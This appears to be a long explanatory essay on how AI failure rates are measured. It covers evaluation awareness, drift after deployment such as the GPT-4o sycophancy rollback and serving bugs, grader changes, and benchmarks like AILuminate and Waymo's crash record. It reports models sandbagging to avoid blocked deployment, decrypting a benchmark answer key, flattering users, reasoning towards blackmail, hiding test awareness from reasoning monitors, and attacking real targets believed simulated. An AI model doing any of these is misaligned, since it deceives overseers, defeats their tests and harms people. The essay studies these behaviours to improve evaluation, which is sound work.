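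Williams and colleagues checked whether deployment simulation looks like real use to a model. GPT-5.2 produced replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, in simulated ones, and in a range of traditional tests. A separate copy then read each complete record and classified it as real traffic or an evaluation. The researchers also examined GPT-5.2's reasoning during the task. They measured whether it explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, and whether it engaged in *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the reply.

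| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the record an evaluation | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. It did as well on OpenAI's private tests as on public ones, so it was probably not just relying on memorised questions. Many of its false alarms in real traffic were understandable, because some users were testing the chatbot's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

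But the detector was answering a direct question. A model that can identify a test when asked may not have considered the question while doing the task. The much lower figures for voiced awareness are consistent with that, but also with a model that recognised the test and didn't mention it.

### What the reasoning reveals

Companies usually measure awareness by having a grader search a model's chain of thought for statements that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks such statements through part of o3's training. That stage aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment tests, yet the share of alignment-test runs in which the model voiced awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero in capability tests. OpenAI suggests that thinking about how a task is graded may be useful for earning reward in general.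 If so, more training of this kind could keep producing such thinking.

A fall in voiced awareness is harder to interpret. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the share of interactions in which the model spontaneously mentioned a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. But Donnelly and colleagues report that when AISI asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, the share of tests the model identified rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* gives 72% and 80% for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Recognition improved in both sets of figures, so a company that looked only at the model's reasoning would have wrongly concluded that awareness was declining.

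By late 2026, models often raised such suspicions in their reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This can't be compared directly with the 26.8% for GPT-5.2, because the tests and the graders differed. Considering a possibility is also weaker than believing it. Still, if evaluators set aside the runs in which the model considered this possibility, only about 40 out of 1,000 would remain, and finding no failures in those 40 would rule out only failure rates above roughly 7%.

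Outsiders often get only a summary of the chain of thought, so they may see less than this. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness in 5.1% of the full reasoning and 2.6% of the summaries.

### Awareness that leaves no words

To study cases where a model recognises a test without saying so, a researcher has to know when they occur. Asking the model changes the prompt, and knowing that a prompt came from a test set doesn't show that the model noticed. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to mark its answers when it believed it was being tested. They used about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained the model to keep the symbol in its answers but stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

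The trained model mostly used the symbol § when the prompt suggested a test. When the system prompt identified the model as one of the fictional models, it used § in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of answers to WildChat conversations. On a set of harmful requests, it used § in 5.0% of answers, but this rose to 94.3% when the system prompt also said that this was an evaluation.

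The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activations before it appeared. They tested ten simple classifiers, 22 scores from a method that translates activations into likely words, and a second language model trained to answer questions about activations. None predicted it reliably, even though the trained model relied on obvious cues. Some of the apparent errors may be errors in the label, because the symbol probably misses some kinds of recognition. In one set of agent tests, the original Qwen model voiced suspicion about the test's purpose 13.5% of the time, but the trained model produced § in only 0.2% of runs. The result is still a good reason to distrust a detector of unspoken awareness that nobody has checked against known cases.

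OpenAI met the same difficulty with o3. In a test that tempted the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between the end of capabilities training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had learned to keep its thoughts about the grader out of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its safety case, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

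### Does recognition change behaviour?

Comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't gives weak evidence that recognising a test changes its behaviour. The most contrived scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise, and they may also be the ones where the right action is most obvious, so a model could behave better in them even if its suspicion made no difference. To isolate the effect, an experiment has to change whether the model recognises the test while keeping the scenario the same.

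One way to test whether recognition changes behaviour is to edit the model's reasoning. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed statements about being tested and measured how often the model then took covert actions, such as hiding something from its overseers. The rate changed, and Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* summarises the finding as awareness causing fewer covert actions. This is direct evidence that a test can make a model look safer than it is. However, Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. The model may also still recognise the test after the statements are deleted.

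Researchers can also steer a model's activations towards or away from recognising a test, much as they steer models towards harmful replies to estimate rare failures. Abdelnabi and Salem did this in 2025 and found that the size and direction of the change in safety-related behaviour varied between models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to check whether test awareness was hiding a tendency to resist replacement. If it was, suppressing awareness should have made self-preserving answers more common, but this didn't happen in either of the two models tested. In one of them, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the rate fell from 33.2% to 22.4% with steering against awareness and to 27.0% with steering towards it. Because the rate fell in both cases, a change in awareness is unlikely to explain the drop, which may have come from random variation or from the disturbance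 that steering causes.

The simplest method is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle partway through a long task. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong one lowered that rate.

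These results fit together if behaviour depends on what the model thinks the tester wants. Gravity7 describes work at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. In one case its reasoning treated blackmail as the puzzle's solution. A test can therefore overstate failures as well as understate them. But Hsu and Arnesen's experiment doesn't fully separate awareness from instruction, because a model that learns a test is about respecting restrictions also gets a hint to respect them.

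The same ambiguity affects a result for Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model clearly used the information, but the line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was one. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It covered only one task, chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work.

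Recognising a test can also distort measurements of ability. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure facts on the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answer key, which inflates its score. A model can also lower its score if it has a reason to do badly. The finished o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of runs when OpenAI told it that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment.

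Anthropic has published a measure for Mythos 5.2 that is meant to connect awareness with action. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how far awareness had shaped what the model did. According to cheema, the judge linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no indication of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Correcting a failure rate requires that information. If awareness only led the model to add a polite remark in all of those transcripts, the failure rate would need no correction.

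The evidence shows that a model's recognition of a test can change the result, but it is not enough to supply a general correction. For that, a developer would have to run the same scenarios with recognition raised and lowered, and publish the failure rate for each.

### Testing on real conversations

Deployment simulation avoids most of the cues by using prompts that real people wrote. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, all three measures of awareness in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. That puts voiced awareness of an alignment test at no more than about 0.05% of simulated samples, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in the alignment tests. In the formula above, a is therefore almost as small in the simulation as in real use, so awareness can add little bias even if it changes behaviour a lot.

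The comparison was favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model may notice that it didn't write the earlier replies, and these figures don't account for that clue. Coding agents may find further clues in simulated tools, and GPT-6 Astra showed more suspicion in such tests than its predecessor. Donnelly and colleagues also point out that many users in WildChat, a collection of old public chats, were trying to get round the chatbot's safety training, and their prompts can look like a tester's.

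Two of the three measures also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Silent awareness is less of a worry with real prompts than with invented ones, because real prompts contain fewer signs of a test for the model to notice. But a low rate of voiced suspicion doesn't prove that there is no silent awareness.

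The larger gap between tests and real use is in what people ask. In ordinary traffic, a model hardly ever has the chance to disable its own monitoring or blackmail an executive. Testers have to invent those situations, and a capable model may recognise them as tests because they are so rare in real use. Suppose a model finds compromising emails in 10,000 tests and in one real company's mailbox. A model that assumed every case was a test would be right 10,000 times out of 10,001, but it would be wrong in the only case where blackmail would harm a real person.

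Testers can keep the invented situation and try to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to do this, and mentions that the alignment tests of Claude Mythos Preview included steering. Such access is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the method works, since the detectors did poorly on Donnelly and colleagues' model.

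A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

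Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written in its reasoning that nothing is real. They are right, because a model that attacks whenever it believes its targets are simulated will do harm each time that belief is wrong. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, since it might have acted differently if it had thought the situation was real.

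## Change after the measurement

A developer with a fair sample, a good grader and a test on which the model behaves as it does in real use will measure the failure rate correctly, but the rate may change afterwards. Hamilton had this problem with the Spanish dollar, which had lost about five per cent of its silver.

A deployed model's reported failure rate can change when the company retrains the model or alters the software around it, or when users bring different tasks. The reported rate can also change when the company replaces the grader, even if the real rate stays the same.

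### A retrained model: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April 2025 update, which combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training.

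Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

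The A/B test was weak evidence because such tests count thumbs-up ratings, which the new training had rewarded. People who like flattery would approve of it in both the training data and the trial. A larger trial would have had the same bias.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for around five days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

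OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. An outsider who had measured GPT-4o's failure rate in early April therefore had no warning that the figure might be out of date. OpenAI has since promised to explain even small updates, to test for sycophancy, and to hold back a release if testers find problems with a model's behaviour, despite good A/B test results.

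### Faults in the software around the model

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's replies had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Introduced | First fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | 5 August | 4 September | Worse replies |
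| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| Compiler bug in the step that picks the next word fragment | 25 August | 4 September | The likeliest fragment sometimes dropped out |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a long run of bad replies while others noticed nothing.

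Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary grumbling and did not open an investigation until late August. The first bug received its first fix 30 days after it appeared. The company's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were noisy. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

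Even an evaluation that used the public service would probably have missed the first bug in its early weeks. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally got 80% on a test of 1,000 questions, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions had gone to the wrong servers and the model had failed all of them, its score would have fallen by only 0.6 points.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product, none of which touched the underlying models:

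- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten delays. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing something. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final reply. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

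Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the word limits. When Anthropic ran broader evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce, and finding its cause took more than a week. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public's. Their experience was therefore a biased sample of what customers got.

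InfoQ also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms it describes closely match those Laurenzo found. One person's files can show that something has changed, though they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for all users.

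### Changes in users and their tasks

A model can become more dangerous because people start using it for something else. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. A tendency to agree with the user does more harm when the user is thinking of leaving a marriage than when the user wants a recipe.

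Williams and colleagues looked for change over time in the ChatGPT data they had collected to test their forecasts. They compared how much each failure rate varied from week to week within a release with how much it changed from one release to the next. The median type of failure varied more within a release, but the most variable quarter varied more between releases, so the largest changes came with new models. They left out GPT-5.4 because its data covered only two weeks.

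The weekly variation is a good reason not to rely on a single week's rate, but it doesn't show that users usually affect failure rates more than a new model does. Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each release, so the weekly figures mix changes in use with changes in software. Some of the variation must also be chance. The GPT-5 sample averaged roughly 15,000 conversations a week, in which a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically appear once or twice.

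A developer could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time, much as the team did with its forecast errors. The developer could have one frozen model with a fixed system prompt answer prompts from each week, or run the old and new system prompts on the same conversations.

### A new grader

Suppose a model's true failure rate stays at 10 per 100,000 conversations. The old grader catches 60% of failures and flags 5 clean conversations per 100,000, so it reports a rate of 11. The new grader catches 90% but flags 10 clean conversations per 100,000, so it reports 19. A chart of the reported rate would show a rise of more than 70%, and a reader might blame the latest model.

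The developer can prevent this mistake by keeping the old replies and running the new grader on them. If the result is 19 for those as well, the rise came from the grader. Williams and colleagues did something similar when they recalculated GPT-5's scores on OpenAI's difficult prompts, because the graders had changed since the original safety report. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 system card that scores in the card's table generally can't be compared with scores from elsewhere, because policies, graders and datasets change. It repeated the warning in its August 2026 update.

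A newer grader may differ from the old one in more than strictness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge of a fixed set of proposals, the new judge gave 93% of them a single score, and 59% of the selected top 30% changed. No single factor could correct for this, because the new scores hardly distinguished between proposals.

A few lines of instructions can also change how a grader scores. To create drift for an experiment, *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the same model as judge but told it to give the top mark only to flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. A company that records only the name of its grading model would have no record of such a change.

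Even if a grader's model and instructions are frozen, its grades can agree less with people's as the cases change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this *judge drift*. For example, a grader that people checked on short chats may do badly on long sessions with tools. Regrading old replies would not reveal this, so people also need to label a fresh sample from time to time.

### Testing whether a model has changed

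In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. On 50 short programming problems, the share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

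Much of the drop in coding came from formatting. The June version put extra marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed them, June's success rate was 70%, up from 52% in March. That gain is only nine problems and could almost be chance, but it is no sign of decline. Still, software that fed GPT-4's output straight into another program would have stopped working.

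*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objects to the first version of the paper on these grounds, and also because its arithmetic test used only prime numbers. The commentary's test added 500 composite numbers without small factors. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither could tell primes from composites. The 84.0% comes from a later version of the paper, which used equal numbers of primes and composites. But about 95% of composite numbers in the range it used have a factor below 30, so the March model could have scored well by spotting those and calling everything else prime. The study therefore shows a large change in behaviour but is poor evidence of a loss of ability.

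More recent methods test directly whether a service still runs the same model. They send prompts through its API, the interface that other software uses, and compare the new replies with earlier ones. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) takes as its null hypothesis that both sets of replies come from the same probability distribution. The test checks whether replies resemble one another more within each set than across the two. With 25 prompts, an average of 10 replies to each from each source, and a 5% false-alarm rate, its median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The differences were watermarks in the text or *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money.

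Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need far fewer queries. If θ₀ stands for the model's parameters at the start and θ₁ for its parameters now, the hypotheses are

H₀: θ₀ = θ₁  
H₁: θ₀ ≠ θ₁

When the model always chooses the most probable next word fragment, most prompts produce the same first fragment every time. But for a few prompts, called *border inputs*, two fragments are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic decide which one appears. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of the two appears.

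The tester finds five such prompts, records 50 replies to each as a reference, and later sends each prompt three more times. One prompt would not be enough, because if the model hasn't changed and the two fragments are equally likely, all three replies will match a quarter of the time. The probability of this happening by chance on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. A real change may break the tie on only some of the prompts, so the test averages the differences across prompts and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a chosen threshold.

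Chauvin and colleagues tried the test on nine open models, which they altered by further training, deleting some of the weights or adding random noise. An altered model scored higher than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. This figure isn't the test's power at a fixed false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold. At GPT-4.1's prices, running the test every hour would cost about $2.20 a year.

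On 53 commercial services over 23 days, the test found eight lasting changes. The provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, had earlier monitored 189 services for more than four months with a related test that needs access to the model's word probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year, and all but three affected models with published weights. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

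These tests can't show whether a change is harmful, and they can miss harmful ones. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests were going to the wrong servers, a round of 15 queries would have had an 11% chance of including at least one of them. The Claude Code faults of 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API, so no test of the API could have found them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed queries and send them to the original model. The single-word prompts used in the cheapest tests would be easy to recognise.

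### How often to measure again

A change in the model matters to users only if it changes how the system behaves, so a developer also has to keep measuring failure rates. Suppose long experience has shown that a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and a faulty update doubles that rate. If the developer grades 100,000 random conversations and treats 16 or more failures as an alarm, it has an 84% chance of noticing the increase, and a 4.9% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed. With only 10,000 conversations and a similar limit on false alarms, it would notice the doubling about one time in seven.

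If the service handles ten million conversations a day, the update causes 1,000 extra failures daily. The update could come at any point between two measurements, so the average wait for the next measurement is half the interval. Sometimes that measurement will miss the increase, and detection will take longer.

| Time between samples of 100,000 | Conversations graded a year | Average extra failures before an alarm | False alarms a year |
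|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 million | 20,600 | 0.6 |
| 7 days | 5.2 million | 4,800 | 2.5 |
| 1 day | 36.5 million | 700 | 18 |

Sampling weekly instead of monthly prevents nearly 16,000 failures and requires grading four million more conversations a year. Sampling daily instead of weekly prevents only about 4,100 more and requires grading another 31 million. Daily sampling would be worth the extra grading if each failure could kill someone, but probably not if each wasted a few minutes.

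The developer can avoid most false alarms by grading a second 100,000 conversations whenever the first sample raises an alarm, and acting only if both samples raise one. With weekly samples, it would then act on a false alarm about once in eight years, and the average number of extra failures would rise to about 6,300.

False alarms from the grader make the doubling harder to notice. If the grader wrongly flags 50 clean conversations in every 100,000, the developer needs about 450,000 conversations to have the same chance of noticing the doubling.

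An alarm also doesn't fix the faulty update, which will produce another 7,000 failures if engineers spend a week looking for the cause. OpenAI limited the harm from GPT-4o by restoring the old version before it fully understood the fault. Anthropic had more trouble in 2025 partly because it had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes.

When the developer plans a change, it can test it without waiting for the next scheduled sample. It can give the new version to a random 1% of conversations and compare them with conversations on the old version from the same days, so that both groups have the same mix of users and the same grader. Because both failure rates are estimates, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling requires about 185,000 conversations in each group, which this service would collect in under two days. In that time, a version that doubled the rate would cause about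 19 extra failures. Scheduled samples are still necessary for unplanned changes, such as a routing fault or a new way people use the model.

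## Standards set from existing performance: AI safety grades and robotaxis

The Mint Act used Hamilton's estimate of the silver in Spanish dollars to set the amount in American ones. Hamilton chose to base the standard on the Spanish dollars in circulation rather than the older, heavier ones. Two current standards for AI systems are also based on existing performance, and each depends on a similar choice of what to compare against. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots mostly by comparing them with small models that anyone can download. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places.

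### How AILuminate turns violations into grades

AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to prompts designed to draw out harmful content. Version 1.0, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified financial advice. For an official test, MLCommons sends the chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. A group of language models then labels whether each reply violates MLCommons' written rules. MLCommons keeps secret which models are in the group, because a developer who knew could use the same models to filter a chatbot's replies and get a perfect score.

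The chatbot's score, S, is the percentage of its replies that break the rules. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

S* = S / S_ref

MLCommons sets the reference using models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. It finds the two that do best on the test and uses the worse of their scores. It does this for the overall grade and again for each hazard.

| Grade | Violating replies |
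|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less, whatever the reference score |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times the reference score |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines "Good" as the minimum acceptable level of safety given the current state of the art. The performance of a small open model has thus become a standard for much larger commercial models.

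Using the worse of the two scores made the norm considerably easier to meet. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists Google's small model Gemma 2 9b as Very Good in English, which means it had at most half as many violations as the reference. Gemma must therefore be the best of the small open models, and the reference score must be the runner-up's. If MLCommons had used Gemma's score instead, the runner-up would have had at least twice as many violations as the reference and would have dropped from Good to Fair or Poor. Any other chatbot with at least three-quarters as many violations as the runner-up would also have been graded Fair or Poor.

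### Errors in the grades

MLCommons assigns grades from the measured score alone, with no formal allowance for error. Ghosh and colleagues think the graders are the largest source of uncertainty. They designed the graders to miss as few violations as possible, so the graders flag many harmless replies. They use the graders' two error rates to calculate upper and lower bounds for each score, and they warn that the range can span several grades.

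They also point out that the reference score has the same bias, which reduces the effect on the grades. The bias would cancel out completely if the graders multiplied every score by the same factor. But false alarms add roughly the same amount to every score, which pushes all the ratios towards 1. Suppose the graders catch every violation but also flag 1% of harmless replies, and the reference system's true violation rate is 1%.

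| True violation rate | Correct grade | Measured rate | Measured ratio | Grade given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 1.00% | 0.503 | Good |
| 0.4% | Very Good | 1.40% | 0.70 | Good |
| 1% (the reference) | Good | 1.99% | 1.00 | Good |
| 4% | Poor | 4.96% | 2.49 | Fair |

A chatbot with no violations would get the same grade as the reference, and one with four times as many violations as the reference would not get the lowest grade.

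Ghosh and colleagues leave sampling error out of their error range, though they list better estimates of it as a future improvement. Sampling error is fairly small for the overall grade. If a chatbot and the reference both have a true violation rate of 1%, each will have about 120 violations in 12,000 replies, and the measured ratio will usually fall between 0.78 and 1.29, well inside the range for Good. For a single hazard, each will have about 10 violations in 1,000 replies, and the ratio could be from about 0.4 to 2.4, so chance alone could produce a grade of Very Good, Good or Fair. These ranges assume that the two systems' errors are independent, and they would be somewhat narrower if both systems tend to fail on the same prompts.

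An Excellent grade for a hazard allows at most one violation per 1,000 replies. By the rule of three, a chatbot with no violations in 1,000 replies could still have a true violation rate of up to 0.3%, three times the limit.

### Replacing the reference

Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in 1.2% of its replies and the reference does so in 1.0%. The ratio is 1.2, so the chatbot's grade is Good. If the reference's rate falls to 0.6% in the next release of the test, the ratio becomes 2 and the same chatbot's grade drops to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues expect small open models to improve, and they intend this to raise the standard for everyone.

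The cut-offs can change too. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reports that version 0.5 gave the worst rating only to systems with at least four times as many violations as the reference. Version 1.0 lowered the threshold to three times.

To prevent misleading comparisons, MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow developers to compare grades only from the same version and language. Developers must also label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete. Language matters because Gemma 2 9b, for example, is Very Good in English but only Good in MLCommons' French results. Gemma may be less safe in French, or the French reference may be stricter, and the grades can't show which.

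As of June 2026, MLCommons still described version 1.0 with the same grading scale. The English grades cover models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A new chatbot could easily get Very Good against a reference that old and still be less safe than most of its current competitors.

A newer test in the same family compares each chatbot with itself. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how much the rate of unsafe replies rises when a prompt includes a trick for getting round safety training. The average rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. But a chatbot that gave unsafe replies 60% of the time with or without the trick would show no rise, so readers also need the starting rate.

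### How far a car must drive without a death

Human drivers are an obvious reference for a driverless car, but fatal crashes are so rare that the comparison takes an enormous amount of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before such cars went on sale. Their best-known calculation, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports it, starts from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

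The blog Driverless Future objected that RAND had counted deaths instead of fatal crashes. One crash can kill several people, so deaths are not independent events. By the blog's figures, there were about 8% fewer fatal crashes than deaths, which would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to roughly 300 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised RAND and two companies for using a bell curve to estimate how many miles it would take to prove an improvement, because the curve is inaccurate when crashes are few. RAND's estimate for a 20% improvement was 5 billion miles. The 275 million figure doesn't depend on a bell curve, so that criticism doesn't affect it.

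Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would be too few for statistical conclusions about safety. The second claim was right about deaths but too pessimistic about injuries, which were about 70 times as common in Fortune's figures for 2013. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that 5.4 million miles in Atlanta were enough for Waymo to show a statistically significant fall in injury crashes.

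### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes these comparisons for all its cities together:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

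All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. The first depends on very few events, since the published figures imply that Waymo had three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

The results are less certain when Waymo divides them further. Its cars have had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. An equally safe fleet would have none about 15% of the time. By type of crash, the largest improvement is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes instead of an expected 169. It also had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, but that difference could easily be chance.

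Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and does not report them separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a significant result on deaths alone. Its total of 271.3 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. RAND also used a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

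Waymo does have indirect evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a useful test of known dangers, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

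### Adjusting the human benchmark

The benchmark for human drivers comes from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, and leave out freeways.

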